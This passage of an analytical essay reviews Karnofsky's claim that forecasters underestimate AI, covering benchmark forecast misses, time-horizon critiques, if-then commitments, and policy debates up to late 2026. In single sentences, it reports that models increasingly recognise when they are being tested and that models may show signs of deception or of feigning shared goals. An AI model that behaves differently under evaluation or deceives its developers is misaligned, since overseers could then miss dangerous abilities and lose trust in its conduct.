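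In September 2026 OpenAI's AI seems to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, though Todd notes that formal validation could take several years. By October AI had solved hundreds of other open problems. Judging by these results, the researchers' median forecast was off by 28 years on a question they had answered 21 months earlier. Todd, who thinks forecasters have been too slow, had given only a 7 percent chance of it happening by the end of 2027.

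LEAP participants also underestimated more routine progress. Todd predicted a top FrontierMath score of 32 percent by the end of 2026, which was higher than most forecasts, but the best score reached 94 percent that September. Most of the panel expected AI's time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it did so in April. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, devised this measure, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that an AI system completes at a given success rate, here 80 percent. However, most forecasters expected no large effects on GDP and employment by now, and Todd says they have been right.

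### When AI did worse than expected

METR also tested whether AI sped up experienced programmers, and the result contradicted optimistic forecasts. In early 2025, 16 programmers did 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well, and METR decided at random which tasks they could use AI for. The programmers expected AI to save them 24 percent of their time. In fact, the tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, yet afterwards the programmers still believed it had saved them 20 percent. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted savings of nearly 40 percent.

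The original trial found a real slowdown, but with the AI tools of early 2025. In a February 2026 follow-up, programmers from that trial took about 18 percent less time with AI and new recruits about 4 percent less, though both results were consistent with no effect. By then many programmers didn't want to do certain tasks without AI and kept them out of the trial, so METR thought the true time savings were probably larger.

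Some forecasts of rapid progress were also too high. The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, has AI automating its own research within about two years. The group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that actual progress on its numerical predictions was about 65 percent of the pace in the scenario. The scenario predicted a score of 85 percent on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5 percent. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) recalled finding the arguments for very fast progress that year fairly compelling. Those arguments suggested a time horizon of eight hours at 50 percent success by August. AI progress did speed up somewhat, but without very large jumps.

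### Naam's case against the time-horizon charts

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam argued that time horizons greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real research. He compared figures that OpenAI and Google had published about their own staff's use of AI with estimates that convert a model's score on an index of many benchmarks into a METR-style time horizon. At 80 percent success, those estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon in OpenAI's real work and 41 times as long as in Google's. For the best models on September 1, the estimate was 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure, which works out at about 12 minutes. Naam added that the gap was growing.

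His explanation is that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark. METR doesn't really dispute this. In a January note, METR (2026) listed ways its tasks differ from real work; for example, many need little background knowledge. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added more open-ended work. METR also had models design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

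The best reply to Naam concerns the 80 percent threshold. Real workplaces contain tasks that nobody could complete as described, an objection Naam lists under "impossible tasks". If 15 percent of the tasks at every length are like that, AI has to succeed at 94 percent of the others to reach 80 percent overall, and its measured horizon falls sharply. At a 50 percent threshold it would need to succeed at only 59 percent of the others, so the same workplace would produce a very different result. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the November report that Naam draws on, describes the performance of the company's agents as uneven, and a high threshold magnifies the effect of that unevenness. An earlier report in the series, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) from September, said the company's system could do some well-defined tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days. So "12 minutes"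 and "a few days" can both be true, depending on how reliable the system has to be and who picks the tasks.

Ratios of time horizons are also hard to interpret. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, William Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 of METR's tasks and found that those taking people 2 minutes are hardly easier for AI than those taking 30. If the same is true of OpenAI's tasks, a small improvement could turn a 12-minute horizon into a 30-minute one. But errors in METR's own numbers can't account for a 33-fold gap. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of about 2.3, while the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent.

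If Naam's 33-fold gap is right and stays constant, real research would lag the time-horizon charts by about 20 months, since time horizons have recently doubled about every four months and a factor of 33 is about five doublings. Naam makes a good case that nobody should read a time horizon as the length of a real job. His case that progress in real work is slow is much weaker, because it requires the gap to keep growing, and his evidence for that covers only June to October.

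### Why the forecasts were wrong

Forecasters often had few published results to work from. When Steinhardt's forecasters made their MATH predictions, researchers had published scores for only a couple of models, and nobody had reported the effect of having a model write out its working or of taking the most common of its answers. A low score on a new test may mean that the test is beyond current AI, or that hardly anyone has tried it. In the first round of the 2022 tournament, superforecasters also appear not to have known that Minerva had just scored 50 percent on MATH. They put the 95th percentile of their forecast for 2024 at 55 percent.

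People also misread the shape of the curve. Benchmark scores tend to follow an S, slow at the bottom, steep in the middle and flat near the top. If a system starts at 5 percent and triples its odds of solving a problem each year, its scores over the next four years will be 14, 32, 59 and 81 percent. Someone who extends the first year's 9-point gain in a straight line will predict about 40 percent for the fourth year, half the true figure. Todd says he made a version of this mistake. Forecasters who know about the S still have to guess where it flattens, and some who overshot on SWE-bench Verified had argued that scores were on the steep part. Straight-line extrapolation doesn't explain the MATH miss either, since Steinhardt's forecasters expected progress to accelerate.

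The most persistent problem was that forecasters doubted a faster trend would last. In January 2026 the best time horizon at 50 percent success was about five hours, and the long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, had seen signs of a faster trend, so she forecast 24 hours. In February a new model reached about 12 hours, with a margin of error from 5 to 66, and by March she expected more than 100 hours by December. Todd had likewise put many forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. Such a compromise is sensible when nobody can tell a new trend from a lucky year, but it produces forecasts that are too low whenever the new trend holds.

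In Todd's comparison, superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI most, experts underestimated it somewhat less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. The 2022 tournament fits that pattern, but the mathematics survey doesn't, because the people whose forecast was off by 28 years were AI researchers. AI researchers also misjudged progress in earlier surveys. In 2016 they overestimated how fast robots and game-playing programs would improve and underestimated how fast language programs would. In mid-2022 they thought AI was still years from writing a high-school history essay, and ChatGPT came out that November.

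## The policy argument and its reception since January 2025

If forecasters usually expect too little of AI, governments can't count on much warning. Karnofsky ends his essay with the policy problem this creates. Officials normally manage risks by applying familiar procedures to dangers they understand. Many dangers from AI don't exist yet, and good rules are hard to write for something nobody can observe. But if officials wait until they understand a catastrophic risk rigorously, the risk may already be too high.

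In his December 2024 paper on risk management, Karnofsky says he thinks mature methods for assessing AI risk could take decades to develop. Nuclear regulators can quantify risk because they concentrate on accidents that damage the reactor core and release radioactivity. Nobody can do the same for AI that helps people make weapons, because there are no past incidents to count and no model with that ability to study. Some people conclude that AI development should stop until the science catches up, and others that regulation should wait until then. Karnofsky thinks the possibility of such a long delay weakens both positions.

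### A worked example of an if-then commitment

*If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024), the first of Karnofsky's two earlier policy pieces, uses the example of a model that could coach a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon. The "if" part, or tripwire, is that the model's advice would give a malicious person a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. Karnofsky pictures someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise.

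The "then" part requires two protections. The company must reliably prevent even determined users from getting such advice from the model. It must also guard the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so well that terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them. A company that can't do both shouldn't release the model or even store it, which probably means pausing development as the model nears the tripwire.

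People who disagree about when the ability will arrive can agree to this commitment because it doesn't depend on a date. Someone who expects the ability next year can expect the protections then too, while someone who thinks it will never arrive has agreed to little more than some testing. Not relying on a date is an advantage because forecasters have predicted dates so badly.

But it requires somebody to name the danger in advance, which is hard to reconcile with the essay. If no one can draw up a lasting list of what AI can't do, it's hard to be sure the tripwires are in the right places. Karnofsky admits that today's commitments could prove irrelevant while risks no one has thought of matter more. He answers that many dangers call for the same protections, such as securing model weights against theft. This works for theft and some kinds of misuse, but less well for harms that build up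 gradually, which he says may not suit the framework. Effects on jobs, one of the risks he lists in the essay, probably build up this way.

Companies also have to find out whether a model has reached the tripwire. The ideal experiment would test whether novices could produce a weapon with the model's help, but nobody can run it responsibly. Researchers could substitute a harmless microbe, or have a human expert play the part of the AI over chat to see where advice helps most. But in 2024 the most common tests were much simpler, such as questions about biology.

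Those tests are deliberately easier than the tripwire. A model that does badly on the questions probably can't coach a novice, so the company can stop worrying about it, but one that does well may or may not be dangerous. The tests are therefore useful only while models fail them, which won't be long if Karnofsky is right about how quickly AI passes tests.

This is roughly what happened in 2025. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how several companies announced that new models had set off early warnings, or that they couldn't rule out that the models had crossed a threshold. The companies added safeguards as a precaution. This is the best evidence that if-then commitments influence companies, because the companies acted before anyone had proved the danger. It also means that easy-to-run tests were no longer giving clear answers. Models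 have meanwhile become better at recognising tests, so a company could miss a dangerous ability.

### Releasing early and revising

In the second piece, Karnofsky compares company commitments to a "minimum viable product", a rough first version of software that a firm releases to learn from feedback. Google DeepMind called its 2024 framework exploratory, and OpenAI labelled its own "Beta". Karnofsky suggests that critics focus less on the frameworks' lack of rigour and more on how often companies revise them and whether the companies resolve the open questions.

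He accepts that governments can't easily work like this, because every change to a law means another political fight. He suggests three things they could do:

- require companies to publish risk practices with certain features, such as outside audits, and leave the details to the companies
- set up institutes that can hire experts and publish advice but have limited powers
- pass laws that shape which lawsuits people can bring over harms, and leave the final judgments to courts

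Karnofsky complained in December 2024 that there had been few public updates, but the pace picked up in 2025, when twelve companies published or updated frameworks, according to Bengio and colleagues. The frameworks vary a lot. At the highest risk level, Meta's calls for stopping development, while NVIDIA's calls for a detailed assessment and approval by an independent committee. xAI bases its thresholds on public benchmarks, so they share the usual problems of benchmarks, including leaked answers.

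Revision can also weaken a commitment. In February 2026 Anthropic, where Karnofsky works on the policy in question, dropped its promise to pause on its own whenever its safeguards fell short. This made what the company had to do under one of the best-known if-then commitments much weaker. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the world could end up less safe. Karnofsky publicly defended the change, which is consistent with what he wrote in 2024. He had warned against expecting voluntary commitments to stop companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities, and had suggested escape clauses for cases where a less careful rival was close to pulling ahead.

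Karnofsky always thought that the framework would eventually need regulation. In September 2024 he guessed that policymakers might be able to base rules on tested commitments in about two years. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, partly does this. It has been in force since January 2026 and requires published safety frameworks, whistleblower protection and incident reports within 15 days, as The Paypers summarised it in November 2026. This is close to the first of his three suggestions, since the companies still choose their own tripwires. In Europe, more than two dozen companies had signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI by December 2025. But Bengio and colleagues found that most risk management was voluntary and that there was little evidence of how well it worked.

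Some critics think the tripwires are too easy to move. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, imagines a commitment written in 2020 to pause if AI showed signs of deception or pretended to share its developers' goals. It argues that models have now met, or nearly met, all the conditions, so companies should pause. The example is weak evidence, because the author chose the conditions knowing what models had gone on to do. But companies also write their tripwires knowing what their current models can do and what a pause would cost them.

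### Direct response to the essay

The essay drew little direct response, and nobody seems to have published a rebuttal or a review. Karnofsky's work on if-then commitments got more attention. Bengio and colleagues cite his September 2024 paper when they define the term, and the newsletter Transformer names him among the idea's pioneers.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of dangers from AI, also makes the essay's main claim, describing AI as having consistently surprised experts for over a decade. It argues that these surprises make every other risk worse by leaving less time to prepare. Its evidence includes Steinhardt's forecasting contest, which Karnofsky also uses. The similarity doesn't show that the essay influenced the survey, since people can easily draw the same conclusion from the same results independently.

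### The "evidence dilemma" in official reports

The official reports closest to the essay describe its policy problem as an "evidence dilemma": governments that act early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for strong evidence may leave society exposed. The phrase appears in the first *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), the work of 96 experts with an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD. The report was completed on December 5, 2024, a month before Karnofsky's essay came out, so the idea can't have come from the essay.

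A note added to the report before publication supports Karnofsky better than some of his own examples do. OpenAI had just announced results from its o3 model, and Bengio, the report's chair, wrote that o3 had achieved a breakthrough on an abstract reasoning test that many experts, himself included, had thought out of reach until recently. The report had taken about a year to prepare and was out of date within weeks. Bengio didn't cite a forecast that anyone could score, and he added that nobody yet knew how o3 would do on open-ended work. Still, his view carries weight because he is one of the most eminent researchers in the field.

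In June 2025, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) took up the same dilemma. The report has close links to Carnegie. Carnegie's president, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, co-led it, and Ian Klaus, a colleague whom Karnofsky thanks in his if-then paper, is a co-author. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues may well have known Karnofsky's work, but they quote the international report for the dilemma.

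How much evidence governments should demand is still disputed. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) agree that evidence is indispensable but argue that too high a standard leads governments to neglect some risks. They criticize, among others, a paper by seventeen researchers who want risks to meet a high standard of evidence before governments commit to strong measures. Yet those researchers also want a blueprint that matches possible conditions, such as a model gaining a specific ability, to policy responses. Transformer noted that this closely resembles an if-then commitment. The two groups disagree less about the form of the policy than about how much must be proved before the policy response begins.

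### The case for treating AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, offer the strongest opposing case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They separate inventing an AI method, building products with it, people starting to use those products, and industries reorganising around them. Rapid progress at the first stage doesn't mean rapid progress at the last. Even if a model could read scans as well as a radiologist this year, hospitals might still need a decade to sort out liability, staffing and software.

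Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want governments to reduce uncertainty and build resilience, meaning society's ability to absorb and recover from harm. They argue that drastic measures designed for superintelligent AI would do damage if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology, with ordinary problems such as inequality. Carnegie published a related warning, *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray* (O'Shaughnessy, 2023), sixteen months before Karnofsky's essay. Neither piece responds to Karnofsky, and the complaint about superintelligence does not apply well to him because his argument only needs AI that matches human experts.

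Their distinction does expose a gap in the essay, because nearly all its evidence is about what AI can do in tests. How much the gap matters depends on the risk. Slow adoption gives workers and governments time to adjust to effects on jobs. It gives much less protection against criminals, who can use a chatbot without an institution's approval.

Narayanan has also pointed out, in Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, that AI agents work best where errors have minor consequences. By that reasoning, cyberattacks should come before biological attacks, because a hacker can keep trying after many failures in a way that someone handling a dangerous pathogen can't. The evidence has appeared in roughly that order. Bengio and colleagues report growing evidence that criminals and state-linked groups are using AI in real cyberattacks, but the main evidence on biological weapons is still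 that companies can't rule out the danger.

The AI Futures Project answered Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). In the group's own scenario, AI speeds up AI research first. Slow adoption by hospitals and law firms doesn't delay this, because the company that builds the model is also its most important user. The strength of the reply depends on the evidence that AI can do that research, which Naam disputes.

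Resilience and if-then commitments are also more compatible than they appear in the debate. In an appendix to his if-then paper, Karnofsky notes that tight enough controls on key materials and technologies, such as DNA synthesis, might stop people from making weapons even if they had expert advice. A government could pay for those controls and also require tripwires.

### Evidence from practical use

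The working paper on adoption that Karnofsky cites found that 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI within two years of the first mass-market product, while personal computers had taken three years to reach 20 percent. In a passage that oliviahelens quotes in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor object that the comparison ignores hours of use and the high price of a computer. They think adoption of generative AI may even have been slower, depending on how you measure it. They are right that the two figures don't measure the same thing.

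The business survey has a similar weakness. Karnofsky quotes McKinsey's finding that 65 percent of respondents said their organisations regularly used generative AI, nearly double the share ten months earlier, but a respondent could say yes if only one team used it regularly. More recent figures clearly show that many people use AI. Bengio and colleagues put the number at 700 million or more a week, with over half the population using it in some countries but probably under 10 percent across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

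The productivity studies hold up better, at least in part. Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023) found that Boston Consulting Group staff who used GPT-4 completed about 12 percent more tasks, worked about 25 percent faster and produced better results. But on a task that the researchers expected AI to get wrong, consultants who used it were less likely to reach the right answer. Early studies of programmers found large gains, but METR's 2025 trial found that experienced programmers were slower with AI.

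The third group Karnofsky mentions is materials scientists, and his evidence about them is probably no longer credible. He doesn't name the study, but he very likely meant a 2024 paper by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student at MIT, which reported that scientists at a large company discovered 44 percent more materials with AI. In May 2025 MIT announced that it had no confidence in the paper's data or findings. Karnofsky couldn't have known that in January. He had introduced the result with the word "even", as the most striking of the three. Without it, his productivity evidence covers only coders and consultants, whose results depended heavily on the task.
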